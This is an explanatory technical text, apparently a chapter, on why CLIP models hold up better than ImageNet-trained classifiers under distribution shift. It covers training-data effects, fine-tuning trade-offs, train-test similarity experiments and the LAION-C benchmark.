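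This account explains failures better than it predicts them. Researchers usually identify the shortcut after the linear trend has failed, and nobody has a reliable way to tell from the images alone which pattern a new shift will produce. Testing on more than one new source partly makes up for this. In experiments by Wenzel and colleagues, accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task predicted accuracy on a new one better than ID accuracy did. A hospital choosing a tumour classifier would therefore probably learn more from labelled slides from a few other hospitals than from a larger test set from the hospitals that supplied the training data.

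## Why did CLIP hold up better on the variants?

Most attempts to build robust classifiers changed how a network trains on ImageNet, and hardly any of them produced an accurate model more than two points above the trend line on V2. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from captioned web images instead. It was far above the line on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, and clearly above it on V2. But CLIP differed from ordinary ImageNet models in several ways, so finding out which ones mattered took controlled experiments.

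### From captions to classes

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them online. CLIP has two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns text into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the text belongs to the picture. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the lists, treated as vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

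The training task, as OpenAI's *CLIP* describes it, is to pick a picture's real caption out of 32,768 captions. The loss for picture b is

loss_b = −ln( exp(cos(v_b, t_b) / τ) / Σ_c exp(cos(v_b, t_c) / τ) ),

where v_b is the picture's list, t_c is the list for caption c, and τ is a number, learned in training, that sets how much small differences count. Suppose there were only three captions, with cosines of 0.30 for the right one and 0.20 and 0.10 for the others. With τ = 0.05 the exponentials are 403, 55 and 7, so the right caption gets 403/465, or 87%, and the loss is 0.14. A model that couldn't tell 32,768 captions apart would have a loss of ln 32,768, about 10.4. A matching loss picks the right picture for each caption, and training minimises the average of the two. Losses that pull matching pairs together and push the others apart are called contrastive.

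CLIP can then classify pictures zero-shot, without any labelled examples of the classes:

1. Write a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a banana".
2. Run the sentences through the text encoder.
3. Run the picture through the image encoder.
4. Answer with the class whose sentence has the highest cosine with the picture.

CLIP needs to encode the sentences containing the class names only once, and the resulting lists of numbers then work like the last layer of an ordinary classifier. Changing the task requires only new class names.

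### Equal on ImageNet, far apart elsewhere

The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. Radford and colleagues compared it with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet that had the same accuracy.

| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
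| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

Only V2 and ImageNet-Sketch use all 1,000 classes, so only their scores can be fairly compared with the 76.2% on ImageNet. On V2, the ResNet lost 11.9 points and CLIP lost 6.1. On ImageNet-Sketch, the ResNet lost 51 points and CLIP lost 16. The ImageNet-A row exaggerates CLIP's advantage because that set keeps only images that ResNet-50s misclassified, and ResNet-101 has a similar architecture.

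Radford and colleagues also averaged results over seven natural shifts, these five and the two video sets. When tested on the same classes, a ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these shifts as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. CLIP models of every size and design narrowed the gap, and neither factor changed how robust they were.

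Giving CLIP class names that matched each dataset added about 5 points more in average effective robustness, nearly all of it on the video sets. YTBB-Robust has a class "person", which an ImageNet classifier can only cover by pooling its scores for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. With the right names, CLIP's accuracy rose by 26.9 points on YTBB-Robust, 8.3 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 2.3 on ObjectNet. CLIP's image processing did not change, so these gains come from the better class names.

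CLIP is much weaker on pictures unlike those it trained on. OpenAI reports that it scores 88% on handwritten digits, where people score 99.75%. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that a mid-sized CLIP model scored 7.45% zero-shot on the wildlife camera photos and 12.96% on the satellite images. It also found that near-copies of the test pictures in the training data explain only a small part of CLIP's scores on the variants.

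### Five candidate causes

Captions get most of the credit in casual accounts of CLIP, since they were its most visible novelty. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested captions along with four other candidates: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, the contrastive loss, and the sentences used for classification. (Alex Fang also led the later study of practical datasets such as melanoma photographs.)

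They ruled out the number of pictures as the explanation because, in earlier work, networks trained on random subsets of a dataset stayed on the same trend line. Those subsets had at most about a million pictures, so they are weak evidence about 400 million. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites more direct evidence from the developers of OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP. They found that their models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer share a trend line with OpenAI's models trained on 400 million. More pictures made the models more accurate without moving them off that line.

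To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both class labels and captions, so they built a set from ImageNet. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, where they still had a title, description and tags, and an old ImageNet release listed every picture's web address. Starting from 14.2 million addresses, they recovered the original text for 463,622 training pictures. For 94% of these, the text contained the class name.

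They then trained a ResNet-50 on these pictures twice, once with captions, as CLIP does, and once with ordinary class labels. The caption model reached 31.5% on ImageNet, 24.0% on V2 and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. The label model was more accurate, at 48.7% on ImageNet. But on most of the variants, both models followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Giving the caption model OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million captions, raised its accuracy but did not add effective robustness.

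The reverse experiment kept the web pictures and removed nearly all of the language. Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training produces robust models. They pre-trained a vision transformer on the pictures alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then labelled each picture whose caption contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, and fine-tuned the network on the resulting 1.7 million pictures. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, while CLIP trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, even though the SimCLR network was trained without a language model.

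SimCLR also uses a contrastive loss, so this experiment does not show whether the loss is responsible. To test this, Fang and colleagues evaluated several networks pre-trained on ImageNet images with SimCLR and similar methods. These networks had little or no effective robustness.

Researchers tested over a hundred variations of the classification sentences on a trained CLIP model, changing the templates, the class names and the number of synonyms. Some variations put random words around the class name. Many changed accuracy a lot, and some raised effective robustness, but only by making the model worse overall. Replacing a share of the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

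The remaining explanation is the kind of pictures CLIP was trained on. The evidence against captions as the cause is convincing, because the comparisons kept the pictures the same. It is a little weaker for the full-size CLIP, because the models in the key experiments had ImageNet accuracies between 30% and 50%, and the conclusion depends on their trend lines continuing upwards.

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) provides independent support. The paper tested a network trained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million pictures with class labels and no captions, and matched its classes to ImageNet's so that it could classify without further training. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points below CLIP's, but its effective robustness on V2 was the same. Some JFT models in the large testbed were no better than ordinary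 ones, probably because they had first been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

### Mixing sources dilutes robustness

If CLIP held up better because of the pictures it was trained on, a mixture of many sources might work best. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six public sources: YFCC, LAION and Conceptual Captions (both collected from web pages), RedCaps (from Reddit), Shutterstock (stock images), and Wikipedia. Each source supplied between 5 and 15 million image-text pairs.

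No data source was best on every variant. On ImageNet-V2, models trained on each of the six sources followed the same trend between ImageNet accuracy and V2 accuracy. Shutterstock was best on ImageNet-Sketch and RedCaps on ObjectNet, while LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock led on ImageNet-R. The carefully edited Wikipedia data had no general advantage over data with minimal filtering.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The resulting models fell on a line between those of the two sources, so they were less robust than models trained on LAION alone. Using all 30 million pairs raised accuracy but did not move the line, while changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Averaging the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model gave the same line as training on the mixture, so a researcher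 can estimate how a new source would affect robustness without retraining on the whole mixture.

They explain the dilution with a linear model like the one behind the earlier theorem on random shifts. Each dataset has a direction that separates its two classes. On the probit scale, the trend line has the slope

slope = [cos(θ₂, θ) × ρ₂] / [cos(θ₁, θ) × ρ₁],

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the directions of the original and the shifted test, θ is the direction of the training data, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how cleanly each test separates its classes. Say that θ₁ is at 0 degrees, θ₂ is at 60, and ρ₁ = ρ₂. A source at 0 degrees gives a slope of 0.5 and a source at 30 degrees gives a slope of 1. An equal mixture points to 15 degrees, with a slope of cos 45° / cos 15° = 0.73. For models with 80% on the original test, accuracy under shift is 66% with the worse source, 80% with the better one and 73% with the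 mixture.

Given these results, "coverage" seems a better word than "diversity" for what helped CLIP. Fang and colleagues call CLIP's training data more diverse, but they varied where the pictures came from and didn't measure diversity separately. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, a model did well on a variant when its training source suited that variant, and adding a less suitable source hurt. Shutterstock's lead on sketches, for instance, may just come from the many illustrations it sells. The experiments stop at 30 million pairs, so any claim about how a mixture behaves at CLIP's full scale is an extrapolation.

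### The cost of adapting to ImageNet

Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and fitted a new last layer on the ImageNet training set, whose labels the zero-shot model had never seen. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about as much as the field had gained in three years. Accuracy also rose by 5.8 points on V2 but hardly changed on the video sets. It fell on the other four variants, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on the sketches, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

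Even the gain on V2 is smaller than the gain on ImageNet would predict for an ordinary model. Andreassen and colleagues fitted a logit line for ordinary models with a slope of 0.9225 and an offset of −0.4896. It predicts 64.2% on V2 for a model with 76.2% on ImageNet, and 75.8% for one with 85.4%. CLIP's accuracy on V2 rose from 70.1% to 75.9%, so its effective robustness fell from nearly 6 points to about zero.

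OpenAI compares this to a student who revises from past exam papers. The new layer learns what helps specifically on ImageNet photographs. Radford and colleagues fitted last layers on 1 to 128 labelled pictures per class, and effective robustness fell as the number of pictures and ImageNet accuracy rose. With 16 pictures per class, the model matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust. The researchers could not confidently explain why.

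Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of networks pre-trained on JFT and tracked effective robustness epoch by epoch. It rose early, peaked, and then declined. By the end it was gone on V2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random parameters never had any. After the peak, accuracy on the shifted images rose by less than the trend line predicts. It still rose throughout, so training to the end gave the highest accuracy on V2.

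At its peak, the best of these networks got 237 pictures right that every model in the comparison group had missed, about a tenth of all such pictures. These pictures came from 198 classes, and Andreassen and colleagues saw no pattern in them. Zero-shot CLIP also got many pictures right that more accurate ordinary models got wrong, so it lacks the similarity to other classifiers that Mania and Sra used to explain the trend line.

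Andreassen and colleagues tried to preserve effective robustness during fine-tuning. They suspected that the networks were forgetting their pre-training, so in one experiment they kept training a network on ImageNet images while it learned CIFAR-10. Its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69% to 63%, compared with a drop to 39% without the ImageNet images, but its effective robustness still disappeared. Reusing the pre-training class list or changing the order of easy and hard images did not help either.

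### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains a new last layer and freezes the rest. These are their accuracies for a CLIP model adapted to ImageNet:

| Test set | Linear probing (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
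| ImageNet | 79.7 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.4 | 40.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 70.6 | 52.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 45.7 | 27.8 |

Full fine-tuning is more accurate than training only the last layer on ImageNet and its near-copy, ImageNetV2, but less accurate on the other variants, by 18 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. So replacing CLIP's sentence-based last layer reduces robustness somewhat even when the features stay fixed, as in the experiment by Radford and colleagues, and updating the features can reduce it much more.

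A small example shows how the second loss happens. Each input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is x₁ + x₂. The pre-trained feature already computes x₁ + x₂, so the last layer only has to multiply it by 1. But the multiplier starts at 0, and every training example has x₂ = 0.

Linear probing moves the multiplier from 0 to 1, which makes the network correct on every input. Fine-tuning changes the feature at the same time. The weight of x₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always 0 in training, but the weight of x₁ grows along with the multiplier. With small gradient steps, the square of the multiplier minus the square of the weight of x₁ stays at 0² − 1² = −1. Training ends when the product of the two is 1, at a multiplier of 0.79 and a weight of 1.27. The network now computes 0.79 × (1.27x₁ + x₂) = x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is exact on the training examples but 21% too low on inputs where only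 x₂ is nonzero.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. With perfect pre-trained features, linear probing has no error on shifted data, while fine-tuning from a random last layer has some error at every point in training, so stopping early can't remove it. Their remedy, LP-FT, does linear probing first and then fine-tunes the whole network. In the example, fine-tuning then starts with the multiplier at 1, where the error is already zero, so the weights don't change.

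| Average over ten shifts | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

To check the mechanism, they measured how far features moved during fine-tuning on one animal dataset. Features of ordinary test pictures moved by 0.0188 and those of shifted pictures by 0.0167, a small difference in the predicted direction. The stronger evidence is that LP-FT moved both sets of features about 20 times less and gave better results. The theory also predicts that fine-tuning should do better when the pre-trained features are poor or the shift is slight, and the experimental results matched this.

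### Averaging the two models

Wortsman and colleagues left the fine-tuning alone and repaired the model afterwards. Their method, WiSE-FT, from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2022), averages the parameters of the zero-shot and the fine-tuned network one by one:

θ_α = (1 − α) × θ_zero-shot + α × θ_fine-tuned.

With α = 0 this is zero-shot CLIP, with α = 1 it is the fine-tuned model, and with α = 0.5 each parameter is the midpoint of its two values. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original. Averaging two unrelated networks usually gives a network that performs badly, but here the fine-tuned network started out as the zero-shot one, so corresponding parameters still have similar functions. Wortsman and colleagues improved accuracy over earlier methods by 4 to 6 points on five ImageNet variants, and by 1.6 points on ImageNet itself.

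Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, found that in many zero-shot CLIP models, a few of the image encoder's output values are far larger than the rest. None of the non-robust models in their collection had such outliers, and fine-tuning on ImageNet removed them. When they averaged zero-shot and fine-tuned parameters in varying proportions, the strength of the outliers closely followed effective robustness. Outliers might therefore indicate robustness without a shifted test set, but this doesn't show that they cause it. The comparison also confirmed that CLIP models lose robustness when fine-tuned but, for almost every pre-training source, remain more robust than models trained only on ImageNet.

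### Newer evidence on fine-tuning

The trade-off also appears outside classification. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) describes networks that reconstruct medical scans from incomplete measurements. Fine-tuning a broadly trained network on one new kind of scan improved its results on those scans but worsened them on all the other datasets.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) disagrees with Kumar and colleagues about which kind of adaptation is most robust. It compared seven ways of fine-tuning on six kinds of picture, including photographs, infographics and quick drawings. Linear probing had the lowest OOD robustness, 61% (±5), and full fine-tuning the highest, 73% (±2). The other methods differed little from full fine-tuning. Differences between the pre-trained models may explain part of the disagreement, since Kumar and colleagues' theory favours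 linear probing only if the frozen features already suit the new pictures.

In the 2025 experiments, OOD robustness was also lower after fine-tuning on photographs (64%) than on infographics (73%), though photographs are closest to the pre-training data. These figures are hard to compare, because the test for a model fine-tuned on photographs probably includes drawings and diagrams, while the test for one fine-tuned on infographics includes photographs. None of these tests used ImageNet variants, so the results don't overturn the 18-point losses on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. But they do make linear probing a poor default for someone who hasn't checked how good the pre-trained features are for the task.

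## Are the variants still unfamiliar to models trained on web images?

ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, so a sketch or a cartoon is new to a model trained only on ImageNet. A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images has probably seen drawings of most common objects. If it recognises a sketched banana, it may have applied what it learned from photographs to a style it had never seen, or it may have seen thousands of captioned drawings of bananas. Its score on ImageNet-Sketch is the same in both cases, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants to sort sketches, but does matter to anyone who uses the score to predict how the model will handle other unfamiliar kinds of picture.

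The ImageNet validation set poses a related problem because researchers usually measure effective robustness against accuracy on it, and it is in-distribution for models trained on ImageNet but not for CLIP. The robustness gains reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* depend on this baseline.

### Two ordinary tests instead of one

The choice of in-distribution (ID) test can change which models look robust. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr pictures, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. They also made an ID test for the YFCC models by matching YFCC captions to ImageNet class names and holding out a balanced sample.

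On a plot of V2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the line for the YFCC models was above the line for the ImageNet models, except at very low accuracies. On a plot of V2 accuracy against YFCC accuracy, the ImageNet models were mostly higher. Each group looks more robust when the in-distribution test doesn't match its training data, because the mismatch lowers its in-distribution accuracy and so lowers the V2 accuracy predicted for it.

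Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both ID tests at once. With x as the accuracy on the first ID test and y as the accuracy on the second, the prediction β comes from

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b,

where w₁, w₂ and b are fitted to the models. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f)).

The trend line has become a plane. Here is an example with invented models and weights (w₁ = 0.7, w₂ = 0.3, b = −0.2), in which all three models lie exactly on the plane:

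| Model | Training data | ImageNet (%) | YFCC (%) | Shifted test (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | ImageNet | 40 | 20 | 28.9 |
| B | YFCC | 40 | 40 | 35.3 |
| C | ImageNet | 70 | 40 | 56.7 |

Models A and B have the same accuracy on ImageNet, but B is 6 points more accurate under shift, so it looks robust. Models B and C have the same accuracy on YFCC, but C is 21 points more accurate under shift, so C looks robust. None of the three has any effective robustness when measured against the plane, which accounts for accuracy on both datasets.

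The real models behaved much like this. The table gives average effective robustness over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, in points.

| CLIP models | Against ImageNet accuracy only | Against both ID tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on YFCC by Shi and colleagues | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Trained on LAION by Shi and colleagues | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Downloaded OpenCLIP models, YFCC | 6.0 | 1.3 |
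| Downloaded OpenCLIP models, LAION | 22.6 | 1.3 |

The plane also fits far better than the line. For the comparison with LAION models on ImageNet-R, r² rose from 0.216 to 0.982 and the average error fell from 9.2 points to 1.3. The rows for the downloaded models are more convincing because those models weren't used to fit the plane. Even so, some models keep effective robustness that the average doesn't show. On ImageNet-R, the effective robustness of the LAION versions of OpenCLIP fell from 39.8 points to 7.5, which is still substantial.

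Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers once accuracy on both ImageNet and LAION images is taken into account. Two models with the same ImageNet accuracy can still differ by tens of points on sketches, and the method attributes that difference to their accuracy on LAION images. Because LAION contains drawings, a test set taken from it partly measures how well a model handles drawings. The method also requires knowing what every model was trained on, which rules out OpenAI's own CLIP. Shi and colleagues also raise a question that the method leaves open, whether the ImageNet variants still represent a distribution shift for models trained on web images.

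### Removing the closest pictures

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2023) tested the effect of familiar pictures directly by removing them from the training data and training again. It measured the similarity of two pictures as the cosine similarity between their CLIP image embeddings. About 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings had a near-copy in LAION, against 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. A CLIP model got 35% of the sketches right when nothing in its training data resembled them much, and up to 69% when the training data held a duplicate.

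Deleting everything that resembles a sketch would be too crude, since ImageNet itself contains pictures that resemble the sketches to some degree. The group therefore used ImageNet as the yardstick. Suppose that the ImageNet photograph closest to a certain sketch of a lighthouse has a similarity of 0.60. They then deleted every LAION picture with a similarity above 0.60 to that sketch, and did the same for every other test picture. What was left of LAION was exactly as far from the test set as ImageNet is. (They started from a version of LAION without internal duplicates, about 200 million pictures, and added the ImageNet training images to it.)

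| Pictures deleted from the training data | Number deleted | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Those too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Those too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Those too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1 | 67.9 |

For each of ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the rule deleted fewer than 300,000 pictures, and accuracy on that set changed by less than half a point.

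The model trained without the sketch-like pictures scored 68.3% on ImageNet. An ordinary ImageNet model with that score would get about 14% of the sketches right, while this one got 44.8%. Removing the pictures therefore reduced CLIP's advantage from about 36 points to about 31. The group took this as a sign that CLIP learns more general features from a large and varied dataset.

They pointed out a gap in the argument. The rule deletes a drawing of a dog if it is similar to one in the test set, but it keeps drawings of other animals and objects. A model could learn from those how drawings depict things in general. Ruling this out would require removing all drawings, which takes a program that can recognise them.

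### Training on photographs alone

A year later the group built that program for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures and 1,000 from each test set by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. A picture counted as natural if it kept fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They trained classifiers on these labels and used them to sort the 200 million pictures, with thresholds strict enough that 98% of the accepted pictures were correctly classified. This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million drawings, paintings and similar images.

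The sorting showed that the earlier deletion had missed many renditions. They made up at least 7.9% of the 200 million pictures, and at least 6.4% of those left after the 12.4 million closest matches to the test sets were deleted. In the ImageNet training set, they made up at least 0.4%. The test sets also contained images of the wrong kind (at least 5% of ImageNet-R, for example), so Mayilvahanan and colleagues cleaned them too.

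They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million pictures at a time. These are average accuracies on the cleaned tests, five made of photographs and seven made of renditions (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, and five from DomainNet, a collection of objects in several styles):

| Training pictures | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
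| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not lower accuracy on photographs. Smaller training sets, down to 4 million pictures, gave nearly the same ratio, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger models too. This is an extrapolation, because the largest training set here is only about a seventh the size of CLIP's, but a steady ratio over a fourteenfold range of sizes is decent support for it.

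The model trained on photographs alone had as much effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but far less on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that training on web data creates only an illusion of generalization. The evidence mostly supports this for drawings and cartoons, but not for the photographic variants, where the advantage is still unexplained. Exposure to similar images may also contribute there, because web photographs include chairs on their sides and cluttered bathrooms, and nobody has filtered those out of the training data.

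Deleting the closest drawings lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5 points, while deleting nearly all drawings lowered accuracy on renditions in general by more than 20. One explanation for both results is that a CLIP model may need to have seen the style, but not the particular object in that style. Drawings of cats and photographs of dogs would then be enough for it to recognise a drawn dog. In the 2024 experiments, models that started from more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, which supports this explanation. A direct test would delete every drawing of a dog and keep all the other drawings, which neither experiment did.

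(Mixing the two kinds worked best for accuracy on both at once. The paper's text puts the best ratio at between one and three photographs per rendition, and a figure caption gives the reverse, so the safe conclusion is that roughly equal shares did well.)

### How much exposure, and what fine-tuning adds

The amount of exposure matters too. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compares how often a concept occurs in the training data of CLIP models with their zero-shot accuracy on it. The relation is log-linear, so accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time the number of training examples grows by a fixed factor. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a concept adds 10 points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another 10. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for similarity between training and test pictures, and also on an entirely synthetic training set. Rare concepts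 may be hard for other reasons too, but the pattern is what one would expect if zero-shot accuracy on a concept came largely from training examples of it.

Fine-tuning on new examples could in principle make up for missing exposure. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied methods that fine-tune CLIP on several kinds of picture and test it on another kind. The similarity between a test picture and its closest neighbour in LAION predicted accuracy only weakly. Alignment, the cosine similarity between the picture and the text of its correct label before any fine-tuning, predicted it much better. Accuracy after fine-tuning could be close to zero for poorly aligned pictures and was close to perfect for well aligned ones.

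Teterwak and colleagues then split five standard datasets by alignment. Every method they tested did badly on the poorly aligned part, where the newest methods did no better than a combination of older ones. On the well aligned part, some methods beat a model trained on the target pictures.

The split shares a weakness with ImageNet-A. Low alignment nearly amounts to saying that the pre-trained model misclassifies the picture, so the hard half consists of one CLIP model's mistakes, including any pictures with bad labels, and was bound to be hard for models that start from CLIP. Still, newer methods did not improve on it, which suggests that much of the recent progress on these benchmarks came from keeping what CLIP had already learned.

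### Distortions that the web lacks

Retraining CLIP takes days on several processors, and outsiders cannot retrain a laboratory's models. The alternative is a test that is new even to those models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, set out to replace ImageNet-C, whose blur, noise and compression damage are all common on the web. They easily found matching pictures by searching LAION for the names of its corruptions. The models they tested also did well on ImageNet-C, with average accuracy close to or above 60% at every corruption strength.

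"Saturated" may be too strong a word for ImageNet-C, though. *DINOv3* (2025) compares networks that are frozen except for a new last layer trained on ImageNet. The error on ImageNet-C was 19.6 for DINOv3, which was trained on images without captions, and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, which was trained on images with text, even though SigLIP 2 was slightly better on ordinary ImageNet pictures. So ImageNet-C still separates strong models, but it can no longer show whether a model copes with kinds of image damage absent from its training data, as Hendrycks and Dietterich intended.

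Li and colleagues designed six distortions that should be rare anywhere, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic cuts the picture into tiles and replaces each tile with a small photograph of a similar colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, slightly bent strokes.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the picture sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.
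- Geometric shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.

The pictures come from the ImageNet validation set. Li and colleagues merged 285 of its classes into 16 groups, such as dog, boat and fruit, and took 273 pictures from each group. They made about 131,000 distorted pictures from these.

The LAION-C paper offers three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C. The first is the search for matching web pictures. The second is difficulty: the models tested had similarly high scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but lower and widely varying scores on LAION-C. The third is the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections of pictures are in the features a network computes. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION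 and ImageNet-C.

The difficulty argument is the weakest of these. Li and colleagues set the highest strength so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing. LAION-C would therefore be hard even if its distortions were common on the web. The distance is better evidence, although it was computed on features from a CLIP network. Together with the oddity of the distortions, it makes a reasonable case that LAION-C is unfamiliar to models trained on web images.

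A hard test is useless if the distortions destroy the object. To rule this out, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-based model on more than 336,000 training pictures with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to about 80% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines, so the pictures still contain enough information to classify most of them. (For shapes and stickers, the paper's own tables disagree.)

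The new test mostly preserves the models' ranking. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Kendall's τ between the two tests was 0.66, which means that about 83% of all pairs of models were in the same order on both.

### People against models

For the human comparison, 19 students each classified 600 pictures in a darkened booth, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and they earned a small bonus for good blocks of trials. Li and colleagues ran 58 vision models on the same task and tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general chat models from 2024, on a subset. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would give 6%.

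| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
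| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 |

The large vision transformers EVA-G and EVA02-L had the highest overall scores. A ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. Li and colleagues describe a paradigm shift from people outperforming models to the best models matching or outperforming the best people.

In the first three rows, neither side is clearly ahead. Each student saw only two of the distortions, with 300 pictures of each, so the "best person" in a row is the best of about six, and that person's score has a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way. In the last three rows, the gaps between the best person and EVA-G are 18 to 41 points, much larger than that margin.

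How the models win there is less clear. Even at the lowest strength, stickers hide about two thirds of the object, and at the highest they hide 92%. Li and colleagues suspect that the models read scraps of background, which would be a shortcut of the kind that misleads tumour classifiers. They also measured whether people and models fail on the same pictures, with

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 60% of the time would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pictures by chance. If they in fact agree on 66%, κ is 0.14 / 0.48 = 0.29. The values for people and models ran from about 0.15 to 0.45, much as for older models. Accuracy has caught up, then, without the models' mistakes becoming more like ours.

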